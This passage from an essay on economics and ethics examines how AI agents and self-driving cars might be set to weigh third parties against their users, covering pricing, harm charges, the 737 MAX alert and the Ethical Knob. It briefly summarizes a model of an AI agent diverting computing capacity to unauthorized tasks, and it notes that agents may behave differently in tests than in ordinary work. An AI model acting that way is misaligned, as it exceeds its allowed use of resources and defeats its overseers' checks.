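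A third tier could also pull customers away from the impartial version, even if hardly anyone bought the third tier. Varian describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between microwave ovens. When the options were an Emerson at $109.99 and a Panasonic at $179.99, 43% chose the Panasonic. When the experimenters added a Panasonic at $199.99, 60% chose the $179.99 model, apparently because it had become the compromise. If AI customers behave the same way, a seller could make a mildly self-favoring agent look moderate by offering a ruthless one at a higher price.

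### A charge equal to the harm

The standard economic remedy is to charge the seller the external cost of each sale. If the harm is 40, the seller keeps 10 of the 50 that a firm pays for the self-favoring version. It earns more by selling that firm the impartial version for 20, so it stops offering the self-favoring one, and welfare returns to 4,000. If the harm is 25, the seller keeps 25 of the 50 and continues to sell the self-favoring version. The charge then raises 2,500, enough to compensate the third parties in full, and the seller still earns 4,500. Everyone is at least as well off as with the impartial version alone, provided the money goes to the people harmed. If the government spends it on something else, total welfare is the same but the people harmed are still uncompensated.

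The charge works equally well with competing sellers, who would pass it on in their prices. At a charge of 40, both firms and households prefer the impartial version. At 25, firms pay for the self-favoring version but households don't, because they would be paying 25 for something worth 22 to them.

| Arrangement | Self-favoring sales | Welfare if each does 40 of harm | Welfare if each does 25 of harm |
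|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial version only | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| One seller, both versions | 100 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| One seller, one version of its choice | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Competing sellers, both versions | 200 | −800 | 2,200 |
| Both versions, with a charge equal to the harm | 0 or 100 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

The charge doesn't have to be exact. The regulator in this example only needs to know whether the harm is above or below 30. If the harm is 40, a charge of 35 or 45 would stop the sales, because both are above 30. A charge of 25 would let the sales continue and reduce welfare by 1,000. If the harm is 25, a charge of 40 would stop the sales and reduce welfare by 500.

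Real firms, however, differ in how much harm they would do, and a flat charge treats them alike. A bakery's agent might hold a list of cake orders, while a clinic's agent holds medical records. Suppose 50 firms would each do 10 of harm and the other 50 would each do 70, for an average of 40. A flat charge of 40 would stop every self-favoring sale, and total welfare would be 4,000. Charging each firm for its own harm would stop only the 50 dangerous sales, and welfare would be 5,000. It would also give the seller a reason to develop a safer product. A version that was worth 45 to a firm and did only 5 of harm would be very profitable if the charge fell with the harm, but not if it were flat.

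### Why AI is a hard case for such a charge

To set a charge, a regulator would have to estimate the harm from each setting, which is difficult for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For the same reasons, a regulator would lack the information it needs to estimate those harms.

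A $40 harm could be a loss of 4 cents to each of 1,000 people. None of them would complain, and many wouldn't notice. People can fail to notice even a loss of a few dollars, as happened in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Rare harms are hard to measure. Suppose the cautious setting of a coding agent leaks data once in 20,000 jobs and the fast setting once in 10,000. After 240,000 jobs on each, we would expect 12 leaks from the cautious setting and 24 from the fast one. That gap is only about twice what chance alone would typically produce, so a regulator would barely have enough evidence to say that the settings differ, let alone by how much. The seller also keeps changing the product, so the regulator would often be measuring an agent that nobody uses anymore. Anthropic, for example, released version 5.2 of its Fable and Mythos models about five months after version 5.

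It is also hard to attribute a particular leak to a setting. In the original coding example, the fast setting makes a leak ten times as likely. Nine in ten of its leaks would therefore not have happened on the cautious setting, but nobody can tell whether a given leak is one of the nine. Charging firms for leaks instead of settings would avoid this problem. Liability works roughly this way, and insurers turn the expected payments into a price. But someone still has to discover the leak and trace it to the firm, which is hard because a person who finds her details for sale may have given them to 50 companies.

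Both kinds of charge are more practical when the seller keeps good records. A log of which setting an agent used, which checks it skipped and which data it touched would help an investigator rule out many explanations for an accident, but it wouldn't show what the agent would have done on the other setting. A regulator could test that by running both settings on the same jobs. This produces evidence much faster than waiting for accidents, as long as the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work.

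### The 737 MAX

In the firms-and-households example, the harm comes with the expensive version, but it can also come with the cheap one. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist wants the cheap version to be worse, and who this harms depends on how the seller does it. If the seller of a coding agent slows down the cheap tier, only the customer suffers, but if it leaves out the security review and sells that as an upgrade, the people whose data the customer stores suffer too.

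On Boeing's 737 MAX, one warning worked only for customers who had bought an option. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert was supposed to light up in every cockpit if the sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing also sold an optional dial, the angle-of-attack indicator, that displayed the readings. More than 80% of the aircraft had no dial, and on those the alert didn't work.

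In its 2020 report, the US House Transportation Committee attributed the missing alert to a mistake in a software fix, rather than a decision to charge extra for safety. The alert had been standard on the previous generation of 737s since 2006. In early 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, to tie the alert to the dial, but it reversed the instruction that November, and Collins delivered software that kept them separate. In May 2015 Boeing reported an unrelated fault, in which the alert could come on even when a sensor wasn't giving a valid reading to compare. Collins fixed this in July by having the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. Boeing tested the fix and accepted it because the original fault was gone, apparently without noticing that every aircraft without a dial had lost its alert.

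Boeing noticed the fault in the alert in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX with passengers. It put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020, and drafted a notice to the airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. Both crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack readings, and neither airline had bought the dial.

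How much the missing alert mattered is disputed. In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said that neither the alert nor the dial was necessary for safe operation or had ever been considered a safety feature. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, also concluded that the lack of an alert wasn't an unsafe condition. The committee's argument was mostly about the day before the Lion Air crash, when mechanics had just installed a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight, a working alert could have pointed the crew, and then the maintenance staff in Jakarta, to the bad part. This seems plausible to me, since mechanics could use a "supplemental" feature to find a fault even if pilots might not need it to fly the aircraft.

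The passengers had no part in the sale, and the airlines didn't know what they were choosing. An airline that declined the dial thought it was giving up only the dial. The theory of versioning treats a purchase as evidence of what the buyer wants, which makes sense only if the buyer knows what each version does. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, so they had more incentive to protect their passengers than most buyers have to protect third parties.

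An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it adjusts a cheap tier to answer faster and tests only the speed, it may not notice that the agent has also become less careful with other people's data. Boeing's tests confirmed the repair, as designed, but to catch the side effect, Boeing would have had to test everything that the aircraft lacking the dial were supposed to do.

Boeing says in its *737 MAX Updates* that it "doesn't put a price on required safety features", but this leaves open which features are required. The FAA was stricter than its view of the danger called for. Once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX, whether or not safety depended on it. Under a rule like that, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the harm, but the rule still needs enforcement, and the committee knew of no penalty against Boeing over the alert. DeFazio and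 Larsen, two of the committee's leaders, later asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to review the FAA's inaction. Boeing's software update made the alert standard again, and the company stopped charging for the dial.

### Competition between AI developers

Without a charge for harming third parties or an enforced rule against it, their protection depends on what sellers and buyers find profitable. Several recent economic models examine how competition affects the safety or alignment of AI systems, and their results depend heavily on who pays when something goes wrong.

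*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one of the more encouraging papers, models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The language model lowers their production costs, but its accidents cost them money. The businesses compete by choosing how much to produce, and they bargain with the developer over access fees. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, probably because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that business but not the industry. The developer can also benefit from safety, even if accidents don't damage its reputation.

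This result is about accidents that businesses pay for. Each business counts only its own losses, so "more than would maximize the industry's profit" can still be far too little for people outside the industry.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows how customers can do well even if no seller offers exactly what they want. Its main assumption is that some weighted average of the AI companies' goals comes close to the user's own. Under that condition, a user who consults several imperfect models can, in some settings, do as well as with a single perfectly aligned one. For example, if one model gives strangers' interests no weight and another gives them full weight, a user who wants to give them a weight of 0.2 meets the condition. Competition would then help that user get 0.2, which improves direct alignment, but the strangers might have been better off with less competition.

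*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that works against its own customer. Firms produce goods with labor and AI services, and each firm's agent can divert some of its computing capacity to an unauthorized task. The agent diverts less if it also values the firm's main business, for instance because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. The firm loses the diverted capacity, so it has a reason to want an agent that diverts less. The paper notes that an agent's actions can also impose costs on other firms, but losing capacity gives the customer no reason to consider those costs.

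Developers also compete over how soon to release a system. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a company risks losing customers to less cautious rivals if it delays a model for more testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) breaks this pressure into parts, including the rewards of beating a rival and the share of a disaster's harm that falls on others. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever when the risk is low but don't race when it is high, though hidden capabilities make holding back harder. They have a reason to slow down because the disaster would hit them too, while a developer whose fast setting occasionally leaks strangers' data has much less to fear.

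## How would an adjustable ethics setting work, and what is the case for one?

The people who use an AI system, rather than its seller or a regulator, could decide how much weight it gives to third parties. Philosophers have worked out this option in most detail for self-driving cars. Under a personal ethics setting, each owner chooses how the car weighs lives or risks, whereas a mandatory ethics setting applies one rule to every car. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, imagines one customer who sets the car to value his life above all others, another who sets it to value all lives equally, and a third who sets it to keep her legal costs down. Lin opposes such settings, partly because users might then be held responsible for the results. The best-known argument for such settings comes from medical ethics.

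### Machines that act on someone's behalf

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar describes a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thought people had given plenty of attention to what the car should do, but surprisingly little to who should decide.

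Millar (2015) thinks the passenger should choose what a self-driving car does when either the passenger or a child must die. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, he argues against the common view that devices are morally neutral. For example, an implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. While it is on, it will try to resuscitate a dying patient, even against the patient's wishes, so choosing its setting is a moral decision. Millar concludes that the device is a "moral proxy" for whoever chose the setting, much like a relative who makes decisions for an unconscious patient. If Google's engineers program the car to go straight at the tunnel and kill the child, the car is acting for Google, although the passenger might rather die.

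Doctors used to make this kind of decision for their patients, and sometimes lied to them about it. They now have a duty to explain the options and let the patient choose. Millar wants designers to do the same. He considers it paternalistic to leave the passenger out, even if the engineers correctly guess what the passenger wants. He also thinks users should actively select the settings that matter morally, because someone who never heard about a default hasn't consented to it. But he would require explicit consent only for sufficiently serious decisions, as doctors do. A car that needed an answer for every possible crash might never reach the market, where it could prevent many deaths.

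A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, but a passenger has no right to risk the life of a child in the road. The analogy therefore gives a good reason to let an elderly passenger tell her car to sacrifice her, which is one of Millar's own examples, but a weaker reason to let a passenger tell the car to hit the child. No doctor would take a stranger's kidney because the patient who needed it had agreed. Millar could reply that someone has to choose, and that engineers have no more authority over the child than the passenger does. That seems right, but a legislature has a better claim to decide, because the child's parents can vote for its members.

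It also matters who counts as the user. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes Millar's proposal as a choice for people who buy driverless cars. But a robotaxi's buyer is a company, which isn't in the car. Millar gives the passenger authority because the passenger could die, and that reason doesn't apply to the taxi company. The firm with the coding agent is in a similar position, since a leak would expose its customers' personal data, not its own.

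### Moral disagreement and the power of a few companies

Another argument for choice is that people disagree about what the machine should do. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports a poll of 113 readers, 93 of them men. In the tunnel case, 64% wanted the car to go straight and 36% wanted it to swerve. About half of each group found the question easy. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% manufacturers or designers. A small poll of volunteers can't show how common each view is, but it suggests that any single rule would go against many people's firm convictions.

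Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024), in *AI Ethics by Design*, make a similar argument about language models. A utilitarian and a virtue ethicist could disagree about whether the same system behaves ethically, and a developer who trains the system one way has already favored some values over others. They propose that each customer write its own ethical directives, which software would use to check the user's requests and the model's answers. All three have ties to Preamble, which sells this kind of software. Their examples are a hospital that needs rules for patients' records and a bank that needs to keep up with changing regulations, and both customers would mostly be adding protections. Disagreement about values is a good reason to let customers add protections, but a weaker reason to let them remove protections from people who may hold different values. Šekrst and colleagues concede that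 respecting many values can easily turn into treating every position as equally valid.

A third argument is about power. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a few companies and models to dominate AI agents, at least at first, so decisions that millions of people used to make would in effect pass to those few. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they have no such control over a model. There is also some evidence that delegating to models would reduce the variety of attitudes to risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, sorting emergency patients by urgency and investing money. The models' attitudes to risk fell in a narrower range than the people's. If everyone delegated to such models and the models' shared attitude was mistaken, nearly everyone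 would make the same mistake at once.

A settings menu only partly solves this problem, because the company still writes the menu. There are other ways to limit a company's power. The Fortune commentary *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) agreed that carmakers shouldn't decide alone, but pointed out that roads are public. It proposed legally required review boards, like those in medicine, with members from the companies, the public, the government and the professions.

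### The Ethical Knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) described what the control might look like in *The Ethical Knob*. They worried that many people would refuse to ride in cars that had to be impartial, even if those cars were much safer than human drivers. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would be under pressure to favor passengers, who decide which car to buy or rent. A knob would let people protect pedestrians if they wanted to, and it might make self-driving cars easier to accept. But if many people chose selfishly, the combined result could still be bad for everyone.

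The simple version of the knob has three modes. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it gives every life equal weight and minimizes deaths. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. Contissa and colleagues apply the modes to three emergencies in which someone is certain to die.

| Who is in danger | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
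|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian or the passenger | Passenger dies | A preset default or a random choice decides | Pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians or the passenger | Passenger dies | Passenger dies | Pedestrians die |

The knob makes no difference in the top row, because the passenger isn't in danger. Contissa and colleagues note that manufacturers could offer much the same choice by selling cars fixed in different modes. The advantage of a knob is that the owner can change the setting, for instance when a child is on board.

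In a real emergency, the car could only estimate each person's chance of dying, so they also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position, *x*, is the weight on the passenger's life, and the weight on the pedestrian's life is 1 − *x*. Let *p* be the passenger's chance of dying if the car swerves and *q* the pedestrian's chance of dying if it goes straight. The car scores swerving as *x* × *p* and going straight as (1 − *x*) × *q*, then takes the option with the lower score.

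Suppose the passenger sets the knob to 0.6, which values his own life at 1.5 times a stranger's. Swerving carries a 0.5 risk for him, and going straight carries a 0.9 risk for the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28, and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because the pedestrian's risk of 0.7 is higher than the passenger's risk of 0.5.

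The general rule follows from setting the two scores against each other. The car goes straight when

*x* × *p* > (1 − *x*) × *q*, or in other words when *q* / *p* is below *x* / (1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is how many strangers' lives the passenger's life counts as. When *x* is 0.6, it is 1.5, so the car protects its passenger unless the pedestrian's risk is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. The pedestrian's risk was 1.8 times the passenger's in the first case above and 1.4 times in the second. If going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian, *q* is 1, and the car still goes straight whenever *p* is above (1 − *x*) / *x*.

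| Setting (*x*) | Passenger's life counts as | Car kills a pedestrian to avoid any passenger risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 life | 100% (so never) |
| 0.6 | 1.5 lives | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 lives | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 lives | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 lives | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 lives | 1.0% |

At a setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death. At 0.99, it would do so even if swerving carried only a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that even the 0.95 choice would be legal. They leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

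The formula can translate such a limit into a maximum setting. If a country decided that no car may knowingly kill someone to avoid a risk below 25%, it would have to cap the dial at 0.8. The dial's scale is misleading, though. Turning it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a life to the passenger's value, while turning it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 lives. Someone who turned it slightly near the top might not realize how much had changed, so it would be clearer to mark the dial with the values in the last column of the table.

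The knob's setting, *x*, determines *w*, the weight on strangers' interests in the coding example. The customer's interests there have a weight of 1, so *w* is (1 − *x*) / *x*. If a leak does 1,000 hours' worth of damage, the coding agent takes the fast route at any *x* above about 0.69.

### What the car model leaves out

The two weights allow for only two groups, the people in the car and everyone else. Contissa and colleagues account for group size by multiplying each group's score by the number of people in it. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the scores of 0.30 and 0.36 become 1.20 and 0.72, and the car now goes straight. But a coding agent can affect its customer's employees, the people in the database and the users of other companies' services, and a customer who wants to treat these groups differently can't do so with one dial.

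The knob's position doesn't determine how to combine the risks to different people, so someone also has to choose a rule for that. Contissa and colleagues compare adding the risks up with philosopher Derek Leben's rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, which minimizes the risk to whoever is worst off. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. Adding the risks favors going straight, with 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. Leben's rule favors swerving, because nobody then faces a risk above 0.6. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. If the four people didn't know which of them would be the pedestrian, each would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved. They think Leben's rule is more defensible for injuries, for example when the choice is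 between paralyzing one person's legs and causing three people to lose one leg each.

The car also needs accurate estimates of the probabilities. With the knob at 0.6 and a 0.9 risk to the pedestrian, the decision changes when the passenger's risk reaches 0.6. If the sensors can only place that risk between 0.4 and 0.7, the setting doesn't determine what the car should do. Some people especially dislike choices with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion, and the knob cannot represent this.

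Most importantly, the examples are all rare emergencies, while most of the danger on the road is routine. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing close to a cyclist raises the cyclist's chance of dying by 1 in 10 million and lowers the passenger's by 1 in 100 million, because the car stays further from oncoming traffic. The cyclist's extra risk is ten times the passenger's benefit, but a car set to 0.95 gives its passenger's life 19 times the weight of the cyclist's, so it passes close every time. If a fleet did this a billion times, it would kill 100 more cyclists and save ten passengers, even if it never faced an emergency like those in the examples. Many other routine choices trade someone else's safety for a few minutes of the passenger's time, which the knob can't weigh because it only compares lives.

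### Attitudes to risk in AI agents

The knob counts a 10% chance of death as exactly a tenth of a death. But most people care about more than the average result, as with the two coin bets described earlier, so an agent that knew only its user's tastes and the odds would sometimes choose differently from the user.

Clatterbuck and colleagues see two main ways to deal with this. The user could have a proxy agent that copies their attitude to risk, or pick a ready-made tool from a menu after seeing how it has performed. Which is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client cares only about the money, she has lost nothing, and a tool that earns good returns would suit her. If she also minds people taking risks with her savings, she needs an agent that is as cautious as she is. There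 is a further reason for an agent to copy its user if it writes e-mails in their name, since other people will treat its behavior as theirs.

Millar describes the ideal proxy as a conduit for the patient's wishes, but an agent has to learn those wishes first. Economists often measure attitudes to risk by offering people pairs of lotteries. In a well-known version by Holt and Laury, the safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% over ten questions. A person indifferent to risk would switch to the risky lottery at the fifth question, and a cautious person would switch later. Depending on the conditions, 56% to 81% of participants were cautious.

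Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against training agents on such answers. People are more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and they underestimate the difference. Which of two people appears more cautious can also depend on the test used. A person's attitude to risk also varies between areas of life. In a German survey, attitudes to risk in areas such as health, driving and money correlated at only about 0.5. An agent that learned from someone's investments could therefore be badly wrong about how early she wants to leave for the airport.

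They suggest the simpler approach of asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the German research, which covered about 22,000 people, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to general attitudes to risk. A developer could then match each user to one of five profiles. For an international flight, the agent would have someone who answered 0 or 1 arrive at the airport six hours early, someone who answered 4 to 6 arrive three hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 arrive one hour early. The agent could adjust to its user over time, but wouldn't apply what it learned about flights to investments or health.

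This method works best if each profile has a known record. American retirement plans have to show savers the returns of many funds over one, five and ten years. A developer of AI travel agents could publish how many flights each profile misses and how long its users wait in airports. However, these figures cover only what happens to the user. A buyer comparing coding agents and the people whose data those agents handle would both need to know how often each agent leaks that data.

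The findings of Sun and colleagues give some support to labeled profiles, because five of the six models kept nearly the same rank, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money, so a developer should test a profile on the work it will do.

### Can developers build the control?

Developers can change a model's attitude to risk, with varying precision. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models a 13-question test from financial planning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 44.6 when they told it to be aggressive and 15.9 when they told it to be cautious. The instructions moved the model in the intended direction, but only roughly. Showing models up to 40 examples of the choices they should make didn't help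 them match a particular attitude.

Further training worked much better. Wang and colleagues wrote a mathematical rule for the attitude they wanted, used it to choose between lotteries, and trained the models to make the same choices. With the best method, the models matched the rule on 85% to 98% of new choices. The rule includes some randomness, so even a perfect copy of it would have scored between 94% and just under 100%.

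The training mainly changed the models' answers about money, and had much less effect on their answers about health and safety, ethics, recreation and social life. This is reassuring for people around a customer with a bold investment agent, because the agent may not also take risks with their safety. But a firm that buys a "cautious" coding agent can't assume it will be careful with strangers' data unless the training covered that.

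*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a way to adjust a model's risk aversion directly, by finding the concept in its internal activity and strengthening it. As the researchers strengthened the concept, the model's choices between a stock fund and US government bonds changed more smoothly than they did with written instructions, which also activated unrelated concepts.

Instructions can have other side effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. Without an instruction about risk, the models bid 2.67 too little on average. An instruction to be risk-averse increased the shortfall to 4.71, and an instruction to seek risk made Claude bid 8.40 too much. Neither change served any preference about risk,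 so a customer who asks for more caution may just get worse decisions.

### What developers owe to users and everyone else

A developer who offers several risk profiles is partly responsible for how the AI behaves under each one. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a developer reckless if it knows about a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions, and negligent if it fails to discover a risk it should have found. They conclude that developers should test every profile thoroughly before selling it and give users the results.

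A developer that doesn't know what its users want has to choose a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues aren't convinced. An investor whose agent is too cautious misses gains, and they see no reason why missed gains should matter much less than losses.

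That objection is much weaker when the risk falls on third parties. When the coding agent takes the fast route, the firm saves the four hours and the people in the database bear the extra risk. Those people lose nothing if the agent is cautious, though any who are the firm's customers might pay a slightly higher price. The firm can also average its results over 1,000 jobs, while a person whose medical records leak has no other results to offset the harm. Buchak's rule is therefore more persuasive for strangers than for the users she and Clatterbuck and colleagues mostly discuss.

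Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer ready-made tools to proxies, partly because some users would want a reckless agent. They would let people choose, but only among profiles the developer considers reasonable. They also point out that one person's choice can put pressure on others. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and cautious drivers have to speed too because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Similarly, if many people buy bold agents, a cautious one may no longer work for the rest.

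## What happens when everyone chooses for themselves?

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that if owners of self-driving cars could choose their cars' ethics settings, nearly all of them would end up with a selfish one, much as cautious drivers in Chicago speed because everyone around them does. Traffic would then be more dangerous for everyone, they argue, so even selfish people would be better off with a mandatory setting that minimizes harm.

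### The prisoner's dilemma

Hübner and White (2018) explain in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that Gogoll and Müller simplify the choice to two settings, selfish and impartial, much like the egoistic and impartial modes of the Ethical Knob.

Suppose Anna and Ben each face 10 units of risk when both use the impartial setting. If one switches to the selfish setting, that person's risk falls by 1 and the other's rises by 2.

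| | Ben is impartial | Ben is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is impartial | Anna 10, Ben 10 | Anna 12, Ben 9 |
| Anna is selfish | Anna 9, Ben 12 | Anna 11, Ben 11 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna's risk is 1 lower if she chooses the selfish setting, and the same is true for Ben. So they both choose it and each face a risk of 11, although they would each face 10 if neither chose it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anna can't fix it by herself, because if she switches back while Ben stays selfish, her risk rises to 12.

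Some people in Gogoll and Müller's model would accept extra risk for the greater good, but only if others did too, and they switch to a selfish setting once they see others taking advantage of them. People also have little reason to stay impartial on a busy road. Suppose 1,000 owners share it, and each selfish setting spreads its 2 units of risk evenly over the other 999. If Anna stays impartial, each of the others faces only 0.002 units less risk, and none of them knows that she is responsible. If all 1,000 are selfish, everyone again faces 11 units of risk. Experimenters have tested whether people really choose this way, using a dial for profit.

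Gogoll and Müller's example, which Pan (2022) summarizes in *Autonomous cars*, has three people in two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths, and a mandate leads to 1. These figures follow if one person travels alone, the other two travel together, and everyone in one of the cars must die. With selfish settings, the people in either car are equally likely to die. With the mandate, the person alone always dies. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a 1 in 2 chance of dying with selfish settings and a 1 in 3 chance with the mandate, so the mandate is better for them. But someone who always travels alone knows in advance that the mandate is worse for them.

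The dilemma also depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose instead that the selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 2 and raises the other person's by 1. If Anna and Ben both choose it, each faces a risk of 9, which is better than 10, and a mandate against it would hurt them both. In general, if a setting lowers its owner's risk by *a* and raises other people's by a total of *b*, then everyone who chooses it along with everyone else ends up at

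10 − *a* + *b*, which is worse than 10 only when *b* is greater than *a*.

When *a* is greater than *b*, the "impartial" setting isn't impartial, because a car that minimized harm would already protect its owner. The reversed example is therefore an objection to banning a setting just because it favors the person who chose it, but not to minimizing harm. A regulator would have to measure *a* and *b* before banning such a setting.

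### Vehicle weight

A heavier car protects its own occupants in a collision but does more damage to the other vehicle, and researchers have measured both effects. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) used police reports from eight American states to estimate the second. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%. According to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the data covered 4.8 million collisions, of which about 1 in 500 was fatal. At that rate, the extra weight would cause roughly nine more fatal collisions in every 10,000. In the published version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) put the increase at 40% to 50%.

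Reckless people might prefer heavy vehicles, which would make weight look more dangerous than it is. Anderson and Auffhammer checked this by looking at collisions between two vehicles of equal weight. Heavy pairs were no deadlier than light pairs, so drivers of heavy vehicles don't seem to have unusually severe crashes. Anderson and Auffhammer also estimated the effect of weight using the number of people in the striking vehicle as a source of extra weight, and got a similar result.

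Their summary in ACCESS Magazine adds that the protection a heavier vehicle gives its occupants is about equal to the danger it adds for others. In the game, *a* and *b* would both be 1. If Anna alone buys a heavier car, she faces 9 and Ben faces 11. If both do, both face 10 again and have paid for the extra steel and fuel. The main cost of this arms race is money rather than lives. AI agents that bargain for their customers, like those in Anthropic's Project Deal, could have the same problem. If both sides buy the stronger model, the price probably ends up about where it started, and both have paid the developer for an upgrade.

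Drivers of heavier vehicles pay for little of the risk they shift to others. Anderson and Auffhammer note that 44 states set the minimum liability insurance at $25,000 or less for each person injured, while the federal government valued a life at $5.8 million. In the published version of their paper, they estimate that vehicle weight imposes costs of $136 billion a year on others, equivalent to a gasoline tax of 97 cents a gallon. California has been studying a more direct charge based on vehicle weight. *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Academic Report* (Raifman, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) examines how such fees would affect which vehicles people buy there.

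Newer data show that *a* and *b* vary greatly between vehicles. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports how death rates change when a vehicle is 500 pounds heavier. (IIHS is an American research institute funded by car insurers.) The average vehicle in its sample weighed 4,000 pounds. The figures are deaths per million vehicles registered for a year, and the last column covers only drivers of ordinary cars.

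| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Change in deaths of its own drivers | Change in deaths of car drivers it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

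Adding weight to a light car resembles the reversed game, because it saves many of the car's own drivers and endangers few other people, so banning it would be a mistake. For a heavy pickup, the danger to others from extra weight is at least seven times the benefit to the driver. A selfish buyer who knew these figures would have almost no safety reason to choose more weight, so better information might help, although people also buy pickups for towing or space. Similarly, if an AI developer published how little customers gained from its most ruthless agent, some might not want it.

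These figures come from Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, which covers collisions between two fairly new vehicles and so leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight* reports that SUVs and pickups are more dangerous to both groups because their tall front ends hit people higher up on the body. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024) cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that for every life the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks save, more than a dozen people die in other vehicles.

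Manufacturers have reduced some of this danger while still selling large SUVs. Starting in 2009, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped to arrange, they lowered the energy-absorbing parts of SUVs and pickups to line up with those of cars. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference was 20%. Lighter models and better airbags also helped. For AI systems, this would mean continuing to sell the fast setting but making it safer for strangers.

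### People with no setting of their own

Pedestrians and cyclists who don't own a car can only lose from other people's selfish settings. Suppose Anna and Ben play the reversed game, in which a selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 2 and raises the other owner's by 1. Each selfish setting also raises the risk to Cara, a cyclist, by 3. If both owners choose selfish settings, their risks fall from 10 to 9 each and Cara's rises from 10 to 16. Anna and Ben would both vote to keep their settings, even though the total risk rises from 30 to 34.

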